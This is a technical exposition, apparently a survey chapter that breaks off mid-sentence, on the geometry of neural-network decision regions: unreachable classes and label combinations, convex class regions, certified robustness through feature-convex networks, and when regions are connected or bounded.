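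Two features are enough for a readout to be able to select every class, however many there are. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves this for the vocabularies of language models. If the weight vectors lie at different points on a circle around the origin, the readout selects class i at h = wᵢ, because the inner product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. The same argument works on a sphere in any dimension. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) hypothesises that the weight vectors of large language models lie near such a sphere, which would help to explain why unreachable classes are rare.

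If the features can take any value, positive or negative, and there are at least K − 1 of them, almost every choice of weights allows every ranking of the K classes. A classifier for the ten digits needs only nine such features.

### What offsets change

When the readout has offsets, class t is unreachable exactly when some weighted average of the other weight vectors equals wₜ and the same average of the other offsets is at least bₜ. A class whose weight vector lies inside the hull can therefore win if its offset is high enough. If class 4 in the example has an offset of 1, it wins in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, −0.75).

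Grivas and colleagues count 18 possible rankings for four classes and two features with offsets. In the example, the six rankings added by the offset all put class 4 first. An offset of −1 also adds six rankings, but they all put class 4 last, so the readout still can't select it. Grivas describes an offset as the weight of an extra feature fixed at 1. Because that feature can't vary, it allows fewer rankings than a third feature that can, which would allow all 24.

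Offsets also make the size of the features matter. Without them, every cell is a cone and has points arbitrarily close to the origin. Offsets can restrict a class's cell to features larger than any the network produces. For instance, if two classes have the logits h − 1000 and 0, the first is selected only when h exceeds 1000.

### Finding the largest ball in a cell

To decide whether class t is reachable, Grivas and colleagues look for the largest ball that fits inside its cell. The distance from h to the hyperplane where classes t and i tie is (zₜ − zᵢ)/‖wₜ − wᵢ‖. A ball of radius r around h fits if this distance is at least r for every rival i. This gives a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, whose unknowns are h and r:

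maximise r

subject to (wᵢ − wₜ) · h + r‖wᵢ − wₜ‖ ≤ bₜ − bᵢ for every i ≠ t,

−100 ≤ hⱼ ≤ 100 for every feature j, and r > 0.

If the programme has a solution, class t wins at the feature vector at the centre of the ball. Otherwise, class t wins nowhere inside the box. The box is needed because an unbounded cell can hold balls of any size, and it also reflects the limited size of real features.

For class 4 without offsets, adding the three constraints gives (2 + 2√5)r ≤ 0, so no positive r works and the cell is empty. With an offset of 1, the right-hand side becomes 3, so r ≤ 0.46. A ball of this radius centered at (0.04, 0) fits exactly.

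Solving the linear programme for every word in a large vocabulary is slow, so Grivas and colleagues first run a quicker search for a point h where class t scores highest. The search starts at h = wₜ. If another class i scores highest there, it reflects h across the hyperplane where t and i tie, so that t scores higher than i, and then checks again. If t scores highest at a point inside the box, the class is reachable. If that point is outside the box, or the search hasn't found one after 2,500 steps, they solve the linear programme.

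### The 2022 survey and later work

Grivas and colleagues used this method to check 150 public models, 7 of them language models and 143 translation models. The classes are tokens, the words and word fragments from which the models build text. None of the language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the translation models did, all from the same group:

| Translation models | Checked | Features | Offsets | With unreachable tokens |
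|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 32 | 512 | Yes | 13 |
| FAIR | 4 | 1,024 | No | 0 |
| Edinburgh | 82 | 500 or 512 | Yes | 0 |
| Bergamot | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | Yes | 0 |

Most of the unreachable tokens were single characters, and the rest were mainly noise. Only two were word stems, one of them "erecti" in a Bulgarian–English model. Grivas and colleagues expect little effect on translation quality, because the models can spell the same words with other tokens.

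In these counts, "unreachable" means that no feature vector inside the box selects the token. The Arabic–English model has 184 such tokens, but the quick search failed on only 40, so it probably found feature vectors outside the box that select many of the others. Grivas and colleagues confirmed for two models that the features stay inside the box.

The number of features alone does not explain why some models have unreachable classes. For a readout with 10,000 classes and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable classes beyond about 30 features, yet some Helsinki models with 512 features had them. The outcome of training also varies with the random seed. In three Chinese–English models that differed only in seed, the quick search left 8, 3 and 366 tokens for the linear programme, which found them all reachable.

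These models are old, and the counts do not carry over to current ones. A later paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, explains how to identify unreachable tokens from a model's outputs, without access to its weights. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still cites the 2022 survey as part of its evidence that having fewer features than tokens limits models in practice.

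Godey and Artzi show that a reachable token can still be hard to learn. They trained models with 576 features on sequences that repeat a single symbol. Suitable weights exist for any vocabulary size, but training with 131,072 symbols did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the output layer, which removes 95–99% of the gradient's norm before it reaches the earlier layers.

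### A derivation for ReLU features

The hull condition assumes that features can take any value, but the last hidden layer of a ReLU network never produces a negative one. This makes more classes unreachable. For two classes t and i,

zₜ − zᵢ = (wₜ₁ − wᵢ₁)h₁ + … + (wₜ_D − wᵢ_D)h_D + (bₜ − bᵢ).

If class t's weights and offset are each no larger than class i's, no term on the right is positive, so class t can never have the strictly highest score. This can happen with any number of features. In the four-class example, class 3 has weights (−1, −2) and class 4 has (0, 0). On ReLU features, class 3 therefore never scores higher than class 4, and only classes 1 and 2 are reachable.

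Several rival classes together can also exclude a class that none of them excludes alone. Suppose three classes have weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and no offsets. The third wins at h = (−1, −1), but ReLU features cannot be negative. On nonnegative features, the average of the first two logits is 1.5(h₁ + h₂), which is at least h₁ + h₂, so the third class never wins. In general, class t is unreachable on nonnegative features exactly when some weighted average of the other classes' weights and offsets is at least as large as its own in every entry. This equivalence follows from separating a convex set of logit differences from the set where all are positive. The linear programme can test this condition if we add the constraint hⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature.

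A single rival is unlikely to dominate a class completely by chance. If the weights and offsets are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a given rival dominates a given class with probability 1/2^(D+1), or 1 in 2,048 for ten features. Training on examples of the class also makes domination less likely, because the network would misclassify every example of a dominated class.

Ties need more care in a ReLU network than in feature space, because a tie at a single point in feature space can cover a whole region of inputs. In the earlier three-class network, A has weights (0, 0) and offset 1, and B has weights (1, 1) and offset 0. If A's offset drops to 0, A can no longer win outright. But both features are zero throughout the quadrant x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0, so A and B tie there, and an alphabetical tie rule still gives A the whole quadrant. If A's offset drops below zero, A has no region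 under any tie rule.

### Unreachable combinations of labels

A readout that applies a separate threshold to each of K labels must have unreachable label combinations when there are fewer than K features, whereas argmax may or may not have unreachable classes. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) illustrates this with three labels and two features. Three lines through the origin cut the plane into six sectors, so only 6 of the 8 label combinations are possible. Adding offsets raises the number to 7.

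For thresholds at zero and no offsets, they quote a formula by Cover (1965) for the number of reachable combinations:

2 [C(K − 1, 0) + C(K − 1, 1) + … + C(K − 1, D − 1)],

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. The formula holds for weights in general position, meaning that any D of the weight vectors are linearly independent. Ten labels and three features give 2(1 + 9 + 36) = 92 of the 1,024 combinations.

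Most label combinations never occur in real data, so Grivas and colleagues tested the ones that do. They trained classifiers with different numbers of features on clinical notes, biomedical abstracts and photographs, with between 8,921 and 20,000 labels. They ran a version of the largest-ball programme on each label combination in the test sets. All of these combinations were reachable with more than 200 features. At 200 features, some combinations from the clinical notes were unreachable, and unreachable combinations became more common as the number of features fell. With 50 features, for example, the clinical model could not assign one patient's actual set of seven diagnoses and findings to any note.

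The remedy guarantees that the readout can select every combination of at most k active labels. It places the K labels at equal angles around a circle and uses 2k + 1 features, whose fixed weights for each label are a constant and the sine and cosine of 1, 2, …, k times the label's angle. The logits are then values of a wave that can cross zero at any 2k chosen angles. Two crossings are enough to isolate one active label from its neighbours, so 2k crossings can isolate k labels. Adding features with trainable weights doesn't remove any combination, because the network can set those features to zero.

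The guarantee requires features that can be positive or negative, so the design puts an affine layer without a ReLU before the readout. If the fixed weights received ReLU features directly, the average logit could never be negative, because the sines and cosines cancel around the circle. The combination with no active labels would then be unreachable.

In tests, the new layer matched the ordinary layer's accuracy with up to 50% fewer trainable parameters. But a reachable combination can still have a tiny cell. With 25 trainable dimensions, the programme could not confirm a few combinations at its numerical precision of 10⁻⁸, although the theory guarantees that they are reachable.

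### Consequences for robustness

No perturbation can make argmax choose an unreachable class, so a certificate need not include that class as a target. Leaving it out doesn't change any other class region, because its logit never exceeds a fixed weighted average of the other logits. If class i has at least as large a logit as all the remaining rivals, it therefore has at least as large a logit as the unreachable class. Two classes with identical weights and offsets are an exception. They always tie, so both are unreachable in the strict sense, but one of them must stay in the comparison. A class that is unreachable only inside a box can be left out only if the features provably stay in the box.

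An attacker cannot make the network predict an unreachable class, but inputs that truly belong to that class are misclassified without any perturbation. Grivas also lists unreachable outputs as a weakness that attackers can exploit by adding crafted examples to the training data. The robust radius does not measure this threat.

We can learn little about distances between inputs from the radius of the largest ball. Suppose we double the weights and offsets of the last hidden layer and halve the readout weights. All the features double and the logits stay the same, so every class region in input space is unchanged. But each cell in feature space grows by a factor of two, so the radius of its largest ball doubles. A tiny cell can also correspond to a large region of inputs if the features change slowly there. If the hidden layers never produce the features in a cell, no input corresponds to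 it, however large the cell is.

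## When class regions in input space are convex

A readout assigns each class a set in output space, but an attacker changes the input, so we trace these sets back through the hidden layers to input space. This is easy within one activation region, where the logits are an affine function of the input. As in the step from output space to feature space, convex sets stay convex, and an intersection of m half-spaces in output space becomes an intersection of at most m half-spaces in input space.

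### Half-spaces per piece

Let N now be the number of hidden units, which is also the number of half-spaces that define an activation region. These half-spaces and the ones added by the readout together define one piece of a class region.

| Readout | Half-spaces per piece, at most |
|---|---|
| Argmax over K logits | N + K − 1 |
| Threshold on one output | N + 1 |
| K separate thresholds | N + K |
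| Nearest of K prototypes in l2 | N + K − 1 |
| Hamming decoding with b bits | N + b for each orthant |

Croce and colleagues give the count for argmax, and Theorem 4.1 of Kůrková gives it for a single threshold output. She shows that a network with such an output computes a piecewise constant function on a partition of the input space into convex regions, each with at most as many faces as the network has units. Her total includes the output unit, so it equals N + 1.

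Starting from a given input, the proof follows the layer-by-layer argument for activation regions, then adds the output unit's hyperplane. The decision is constant on the resulting set. The sets built around two different inputs either coincide or don't overlap, so they partition the input space.

The bound on faces depends only on the number of units, but the number of regions also depends on how the units are arranged in layers. Kůrková uses the bound to estimate the effect of random perturbations.

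A short derivation extends the theorem from one output to several. The networks in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) have ReLUs in the hidden layers and any number of linear output units. Linear units have no kinks, so adding more doesn't change the activation regions. With K thresholds, each output adds one hyperplane per activation region, which gives N + K half-spaces.

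These counts are upper limits. The example network has the hidden units h1 = max(0, x1) and h2 = max(0, x2) and the logits zA = 1, zB = h1 + h2 and zC = 2·h1 − 1, so N + K − 1 is 4. In the quadrant where both units are active, class B's piece satisfies

x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ x1 − 1.

Adding the last two conditions gives 2·x2 ≥ 0, so x2 ≥ 0 is redundant and the piece has only three faces.

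### From pieces to whole class regions

A class region is the union of its pieces over all activation regions and is usually not convex. In the example network, B has one piece where both units are active and another where x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 1. The inputs (−1, 1.2) and (1, 0.1) both belong to B, with zB equal to 1.2 and 1.1. At their midpoint (0, 0.65), zB is 0.65, so the midpoint belongs to A.

The regions of A and C are convex. A wins where max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) ≤ 1. The left side is the largest of 0, x1, x2 and x1 + x2, so A's region is the intersection of three half-spaces:

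x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.

C's logit can exceed A's only if x1 > 1. When x1 > 1, it exceeds B's if x1 > 1 + max(0, x2). Apart from ties, C's region is therefore the wedge where x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ x1 − 1.

A convex class region can have more faces than the limit for each of its pieces. For example, a network with d inputs can have the 2d hidden units max(0, xⱼ) and max(0, −xⱼ). These units sum to |x₁| + … + |x_d|, so a threshold at 1 produces an l1 ball, which has 2ᵈ faces. With ten inputs, each piece is an intersection of at most 21 half-spaces, but the ball has 1,024 faces.

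Liu and Yang (2026) prove in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that a finite ReLU network can separate two classes with a positive margin if and only if finitely many closed convex sets can cover each class, with every set in one cover a positive distance from every set in the other. When such covers exist, two hidden layers are enough.

A short construction shows why two layers are enough. Let P₁, P₂, … cover the first class and Q₁, Q₂, … the second. For each pair, choose an affine function fᵢⱼ that is at most 0 on Pᵢ and at least 1 on Qⱼ. The first hidden layer computes max(0, fᵢⱼ) for every pair, and the second computes

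uᵢ = max(0, 1 − Σⱼ max(0, fᵢⱼ)).

On Pᵢ every term of the sum is zero, so uᵢ is 1. On Qⱼ the sum is at least 1 for every i, so every uᵢ is 0. The output u₁ + u₂ + … − 1/2 is therefore at least 1/2 on the first class and exactly −1/2 on the second.

For the converse, suppose the output is at least m on one class and at most −m on the other, for some positive m. Within each activation region, each condition defines a polyhedron of inputs. There are finitely many of these polyhedra, and the output changes at a limited rate, so polyhedra for opposite classes can't come arbitrarily close.

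### A condition that makes one class convex

A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two inputs is at most the same weighted average of its values at those inputs. Class i has a convex region if zⱼ − zᵢ is a convex function of the input for every other class j. Suppose x and y both belong to class i. Then each zⱼ − zᵢ is at most 0 at both inputs, so by convexity it is at most 0 on the whole segment between them, and the segment belongs to class i. The argument also works if a tie rule requires some of these differences to be below 0 instead of at most 0.

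Class A in the example network meets this condition, because zB − zA = h1 + h2 − 1 and zC − zA = 2·h1 − 2 are both convex. Class C doesn't meet it, because zA − zC = 2 − 2·h1 bends downwards at x1 = 0, but its region is still convex. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the shape of a region depends only on where the differences are negative.

Two classes can both meet the condition only if the difference between their logits is affine, because a function and its negative are both convex only when the function is affine. If every class meets the condition, all the differences are affine and the network makes the same decisions as a single affine layer.

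Checking the condition in a trained network requires knowing how the logits change from one activation region to the next. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, two regions that share a face differ in the state of exactly one hidden unit. The input to this unit, u(x), is zero on the face. On the side where the unit is active, it adds c·u(x) to the logit difference zⱼ − zᵢ, where c is the unit's total weight on this difference through the active units of later layers. The difference bends upwards at the face if c is positive and downwards if c is negative.

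A continuous piecewise affine function is convex exactly when it doesn't bend downwards at any face. This is because a function is convex along a straight line if its slope never falls, and here the slope changes only where the line crosses a face. We therefore only need to check the sign of one number, c, for each face and rival class. For zA − zB in the example, c is −1 at the face x1 = 0. The border between A and B crosses this face at (0, 1), where B's region has an inward corner of 225 degrees.

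The number of faces makes this check impractical for all but small networks. Gaines and Bi enumerated the regions of networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units each. These networks had about 5 million regions on average, with 9.8 neighbours per region, so about 25 million faces. The average number of neighbours was close to its upper limit of 2d, which is 10 here. They also prove several other results about how the regions fit together:

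- Every region has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of d and the number of units in the first layer.
- Adding units to the last layer, or in a new layer after it, never lowers the average number of neighbours. In a network with one hidden layer, the average tends to 2d as the layer grows.
- In a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m units, one can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, however many inputs the network has.

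The limit on crossings is very loose in practice. The limit is 83,521 for the networks with 5 million regions, but Gaines and Bi estimate that about 71 crossings are enough.

Regions that contain training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which is the upper limit on the average number. This held for a housing dataset and for the last layers of two image classifiers, where the "inputs" were hidden vectors with 5 or 10 entries. Gaines and Bi do not yet have a full explanation for this.

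### When every class is convex

The separating-hyperplane argument for output space requires only that the classes are convex and together fill the space, so it also applies to input space. If all K class regions are convex, each is an intersection of at most K − 1 half-spaces, except perhaps for points on its boundary.

When the class regions are convex, depth adds no new region shapes. In a ten-class network, for example, each region has at most nine faces, however many layers the network has. With K classes, a single affine layer can give one class any intersection of K − 1 half-spaces. This is done by setting that class's logit to 0 and making each other class's logit positive only outside a different one of the half-spaces.

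The result also implies that if any class region needs more than K − 1 half-spaces, at least one class region is not convex. In the example, class A's region has three faces and K − 1 is 2, so B's or C's region must be non-convex. With two classes, both regions can be convex only if the border is a single hyperplane or one class is empty.

Depth can still produce new arrangements of these shapes. Suppose class 1 is the left half of the plane, class 2 the upper right quadrant and class 3 the lower right quadrant. No single affine layer with argmax can produce this division. The differences z₁ − z₂ and z₁ − z₃ would have to be zero on the line x₁ = 0, so both would be multiples of x₁. Then z₂ − z₃ would also be a multiple of x₁, and its sign couldn't depend on x₂, as it must to separate classes 2 and 3.

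A deeper ReLU network can produce it with the logits

z₁ = 0, z₂ = x1 + g and z₃ = x1,

where g is x2 limited to the range from −|x1|/2 to |x1|/2. If x1 is negative, z₂ and z₃ are both negative, so class 1 wins. If x1 is positive, both are positive, and the sign of x2 decides between them. ReLU layers can compute g because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t) and the smaller of s and t is t − max(0, t − s).

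### Input-convex and feature-convex classifiers

Making every class convex would give up most of what the hidden layers can do, but a network can be designed to make one class convex. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, do this for problems where attackers want only one kind of error. A spammer, for instance, wants the filter to classify spam as ordinary mail, not the reverse. They call the class that needs protection, here spam, the sensitive class. Their network makes the other class convex, so the sensitive class lies outside the convex region.

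Their classifier has a single output g and picks the sensitive class if g > 0. To make g convex, they use an input-convex network, an architecture they credit to Amos and colleagues. Its layers compute

xₗ = max(0, Aₗ xₗ₋₁ + bₗ + Cₗ x₀),

where x₀ is the input. From the second layer on, the entries of Aₗ can't be negative, while the entries of Cₗ can have either sign. If all the units in one layer are convex functions of the input, so is any sum of them with nonnegative weights. Adding an affine function of x₀ keeps the sum convex, and so does taking the maximum with zero. The output layer follows the same rule without the maximum, so g is convex too.

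The set where g ≤ 0 is then convex and closed. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that every nonempty closed convex set is the region of the non-sensitive class for some convex g, such as the distance to the set. On a bounded region, ReLU networks of this kind can match the decisions of any convex g except on a set of arbitrarily small volume.

Convexity leads directly to a certificate. A convex function lies above each of its tangent planes, so g can't fall faster than the tangent plane at x in any direction. If g(x) is positive, no perturbation smaller than

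r(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖*

can bring it down to zero. Here ∇g is the gradient and ‖·‖* is the dual norm, which is l2 for l2 perturbations, l-infinity for l1 perturbations and l1 for l-infinity perturbations. Computing r takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

We can apply this certificate to the example network by merging B and C into a sensitive class "not A" with g = h1 + h2 − 1. At the input (3, 0.5), g is 2.5 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the certified l2 radius is 2.5/√2, or 1.77. This is the distance to the line x1 + x2 = 1, and all of A's region lies on the far side of that line. The nearest point of A's region is the corner (1, 0), which is 2.06 away. At (2, 2), the certificate is exact because the nearest point on the line belongs to A's region.

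Inputs inside the convex region are harder to certify than inputs outside it. For an input outside, we need a lower bound on g over a ball, and a single tangent plane provides one. Certifying an input inside requires an upper bound. For l-infinity perturbations the ball is a cube, and the maximum of a convex function over a cube can lie at any of its 2ᵈ corners.

A convex region may also be too simple for the data. If one class forms a cluster and the other forms a ring around it, no convex set contains the ring without the cluster, so an input-convex classifier can't protect the cluster. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore apply a fixed feature map φ before the convex function. A feature-convex classifier computes g(φ(x)), and the certificate becomes

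r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (L ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*),

where L limits how much φ can magnify a perturbation. Their main choice is φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the training images. L is at most 2 for l1, √2 for l2 and 1 for l-infinity.

With a feature map, the region of the non-sensitive class in input space may not be convex. In one dimension, for example, g = 1 − |x| is not convex in x, but it is affine in the pair (x, |x|). The sensitive class is the interval from −1 to 1, and the non-sensitive class is everything outside it, which is not a convex set. At x = 0, the l2 formula gives a certified radius of 0.71, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.

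Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on four two-class problems: the digits 3 and 8, malware files shown as images, shirts and T-shirts, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On the digits and malware, the classifier was accurate without a feature map, so one of the two regions was convex in input space. The certified l1 radii were similar to or larger than those of all competing methods on every problem. The l2 and l-infinity radii were comparable to those of methods designed for one norm, but not the largest.

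Computing a certificate took 0.003 seconds or less per input. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input, took 2 to 115 seconds. The certifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs, took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius. One of the methods designed for l2 was faster on the digits but slower on the two clothing and animal problems.

Each pixel in the malware images represents one byte of the file, so a certified l1 radius of r means that changing any r bytes can't hide the malware. The certified radii are large, but Pfrommer and colleagues expect little immediate practical benefit, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does. Adding a constant to g can also enlarge the radii, but then more of the other class is misclassified. For their comparisons, they therefore set the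 threshold so that both classes have equal accuracy.

Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image in their training set as a weighted average of all 5,000 dog images, and each dog image from all the cats. Even the best reconstruction had an l1 error of 52, with pixel values between 0 and 1. No cat therefore lies in the convex hull of the dogs or vice versa, so some input-convex ReLU network classifies the whole training set correctly. But the input-convex network they trained without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on that set, and they leave finding a perfect one as an open problem.

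They suggest that high dimension makes this kind of separation easy, and prove a bound for random data. Suppose the two classes have m and n points, drawn uniformly from a cube in d dimensions. The probability that some convex set contains all of one class and none of the other is at least

1 − (1 − m! n!/(m + n)!)ᵈ,

and it is 1 if d ≥ m + n. The CIFAR-10 problem has 5,000 images per class and 3,072 numbers per image, so d is smaller than m + n and the formula gives practically zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the result for cats and dogs.

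The method extends to more classes if the sensitive class's logit is convex and all the others are concave (convex when multiplied by −1). The sensitive logit minus any other is then convex, and the smallest of the resulting certificates protects the class. Making the sensitive class's region convex would instead require a concave logit for that class and convex logits for the others. If all the logits are convex, their differences may be neither convex nor concave, so the certificate no longer works. The example network has three convex logits, but B's region is not convex.

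### The border as a tropical hypersurface

Tropical geometry describes the borders between classes for any ReLU network, whether or not the class regions are convex. It uses an arithmetic in which taking the maximum replaces addition, and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. A polynomial in this arithmetic is a maximum of finitely many affine functions, which some definitions require to have whole-number slopes. The counterpart of the polynomial's zeros is its tropical hypersurface, the set of inputs where two or more of the affine functions tie for the maximum. The function has a kink at these inputs.

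We can write every logit as P − Q, where P and Q are maxima of affine functions and therefore convex. An affine layer preserves this form, because a negative weight only swaps the roles of P and Q. A ReLU preserves it too, since

max(0, P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q.

The difference between two logits, zⱼ − zᵢ, also has this form, and the two classes tie where P = Q. At each such input, one of P's affine functions and one of Q's both equal max(P, Q), so the border is part of the tropical hypersurface of max(P, Q). The rest consists of the kinks in P where P > Q and the kinks in Q where Q > P.

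For classes A and B in the example, P is max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2) and Q is 1, so

max(P, Q) = max(1, x1, x2, x1 + x2).

The hypersurface has five flat parts. Three form the border between zA and zB, along x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 1. The other two are rays along the axes, one with x1 = 0 and x2 ≥ 1, the other with x2 = 0 and x1 ≥ 1.

The slopes of the four affine functions, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are the corners of a square. Each flat part of the hypersurface is perpendicular to the segment joining the slopes of the two functions that tie there. These segments are the four sides of the square and one diagonal. Three of them meet at (0, 0), the slope of the constant function 1, and correspond to the three faces of A's region. A's region is convex because Q is affine. In general, the region of class i is convex if Q is affine for every rival, because every difference zⱼ − zᵢ is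 then convex.

### Measuring convexity in trained networks

A region that isn't convex may still contain most of the segments between its points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* measures how close the class regions in each layer are to convex, using two scores between 0 and 1. Both scores use the network's own predictions to define the classes. For pretrained networks, these predictions come from a linear layer trained on top of the last hidden layer.

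The Euclidean score uses random pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class. For each pair, it uses ten equally spaced points on the segment between their hidden vectors at a given layer. The rest of the network classifies these points, and the score is the share assigned to the pair's class, averaged over all pairs. In the example network, about 29% of the segment from (−1, 1.2) to (1, 0.1) lies in B's region, so this pair would score about 0.29 with many points instead of ten. A score of 1 doesn't prove convexity, because it tests only the sampled segments.

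The graph score uses paths through the data instead of segments. It links each hidden vector to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path between two vectors of the same class. The score is the share of intermediate vectors on the path that also belong to that class. It is 1 if the two vectors are direct neighbours and 0 if no path connects them.

The two scores can disagree. A curved band of data can have a perfect graph score even though straight segments between its points leave the band. A class made of two separate clusters can lie within one convex region, but the shortest path between the clusters in the graph may pass through data from another class.

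The study applies these scores to models of images, sound, text, human movement and medical images. Several of the models are transformers, which are not ReLU networks in the sense used here. The image experiments use 50 images from each of 1,000 classes and a pretrained model, data2vec, with hidden vectors of 768 numbers at each of 12 layers. Classes in the last layer are always convex in the Euclidean sense, as shown earlier, so Euclidean scores are informative only at earlier layers. The exact values depend on the number of classes and examples per class, and are not comparable between kinds of data. Random class labels provide a baseline.

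The study finds approximately convex classes in all of these fields, and fine-tuning a model on the labels generally makes them more convex. Classes that are more convex in the pretrained model also tend to have higher recall after fine-tuning, meaning the model recognises a larger share of their examples. These scores measure convexity in the spaces of hidden vectors, and a class that is convex there may not be convex in input space. In the example network, B's region is not convex in input space, but in terms of h1 and h2 it is convex because it is the intersection of the half-spaces h1 + h2 ≥ 1 and h2 ≥ h1 − 1.

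## Whether class regions are connected and bounded

A set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it, and bounded if some ball contains all of it. Every convex set is connected, because the straight segment between any two of its points is a path inside it. A connected set may not be convex, and both kinds of set can be bounded or unbounded. In the plane, a ring is connected and bounded but not convex, a half-plane is convex but unbounded, and two separate discs together form a set that is bounded but not connected. In the example network, class B's region is connected and unbounded but not convex.

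### When a narrow network has connected regions

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every argmax class region is connected under these conditions:

- The first hidden layer has at most d units, where d is the number of inputs, and no later hidden layer has more units than the one before it.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank.
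- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and takes every real value.

The theorem holds for any number of classes. Leaky ReLU, which returns t for positive t and αt for negative t with α between 0 and 1, meets the condition on the activation function. ReLU doesn't, because it is constant for negative t and never returns a negative number. For networks with a single hidden layer, the activation function doesn't have to take every real value, so the theorem also covers the logistic function.

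The proof works backwards from feature space, where a class is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore connected. Undoing the activation function keeps the set connected because the function has a continuous inverse. Undoing an affine map replaces each vector with all the vectors that the map sends to it. If the map has full rank and the layer is no wider than the one before it, these vectors always form a nonempty flat set, and all the flat sets are parallel, so the result is still connected. If the layer is wider, the map doesn't reach some vectors, and losing them may disconnect the region.

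Limiting every layer to at most d units is therefore not enough to guarantee connected regions. Nguyen and colleagues give a leaky-ReLU network with two inputs and hidden layers of one and two units, whose output depends only on x1 + x2. The network predicts class 1 where this sum is above 2 or below −4, so the region consists of two separate half-planes. (The paper prints "and" instead of "or", which would make the region empty.) A weight matrix without full rank can split a region in the same way, but almost all matrices have full rank. The limit on width is also tight, since a single hidden layer of three leaky-ReLU units learned a disconnected region in their experiments with two inputs.

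### A disconnected region with ReLU

Nguyen and colleagues also show that the theorem fails for ReLU. Their counterexample has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and two classes, and its hidden weight matrices have full rank. As in the example network, the first layer computes h1 = max(0, x1) and h2 = max(0, x2). Up to a factor of √2, class 1 leads class 2 by

1 − h1 − h2 + 3·max(0, h2 − h1 − 3).

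If the last term is zero, class 1 wins where h1 + h2 < 1. If it is positive, class 1 wins where h2 > 2·h1 + 4. Class 1 therefore wins at (0, 0) and (0, 5), but class 2 wins everywhere in the strip 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 4, which separates the two points.

The two parts would meet where h1 < −1, but the first ReLU keeps h1 from being negative. Replacing both ReLUs with leaky ReLUs of slope 0.01 connects the parts, because the network then meets all the conditions of the theorem. But a path from (0, 0) to (0, 5) inside class 1 must cross the line h2 = h1 + 3 at a point with h1 < −1, which means x1 < −100. The shortest such path is therefore over 200 long, although the two points are 5 apart.

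### Do forced connections create adversarial inputs?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that narrow networks are easier to attack. Suppose a class really has two separate parts, with another class between them. A network that must connect the parts will assign some inputs between them to the wrong class, and an attacker can use these inputs.

They test this on rotated copies of a single handwritten 1. The "red" class contains rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the "blue" class contains rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The network has 784 inputs and one layer of 784 leaky-ReLU units, so its blue region must be connected. They perturb a red image until the network classifies it as blue, then connect it by straight segments to a left-rotated blue image and a right-rotated one. At 10,000 points along each segment, the network predicts blue with high confidence,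 although many of the images look red. In a second network, which has 200 hidden units and classifies all ten digits, a similar path connects two 5s through an altered 4.

The experiment doesn't show that the forced connection causes the vulnerability. An ordinary attack produces the perturbed image before any search for a path, and the experiment includes no wider network for comparison. ReLU networks also have adversarial inputs, although the theorem doesn't force their regions to be connected.

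The theorem also doesn't restrict where the connection runs. In the leaky-ReLU example above, it lies far from both points, and for images it could lie outside the range of valid pixel values. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, construct a narrow network with a class region that is disconnected within a square of inputs. The argument of Nguyen and colleagues shows that errors must exist if the true classes fill the whole input space, but an error on a long path need not be close to any correctly classified input.

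### How many bounded components a region can have

Beise and colleagues prove that every connected component of every argmax region is unbounded if no layer has more than d units. Their theorem covers ReLU and continuous, strictly monotonic activation functions, and doesn't require the weight matrices to have full rank. The output layer counts towards the width, so the theorem assumes K ≤ d for K classes, although the proof also works for K = d + 1.

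With d + 2 classes, a region can be bounded even without hidden layers. For example, take two inputs and the four logits

0, x1 − 1, x2 − 1 and −x1 − x2 − 1.

The first class wins inside the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1).

A ReLU network with n ≥ 2 inputs and one thresholded output can have a nonempty bounded decision region (the set of inputs on one side of the threshold) only if some hidden layer has more than n units. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) reprove this in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*. They also show that if a ReLU network has n inputs, one hidden layer of n + 1 units and one thresholded output, each of its two decision regions has at most one bounded component. The threshold must be "transversal", so it cannot equal the output's value at a corner of an activation region or on a piece where the output is constant.

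Three hidden units are enough to enclose a region in the plane. The sum

max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) + max(0, −x1 − x2)

is below 1 exactly where x1, x2 and x1 + x2 all lie between −1 and 1, which is a hexagon. More units allow more bounded components. With one input, for instance, the four-unit function

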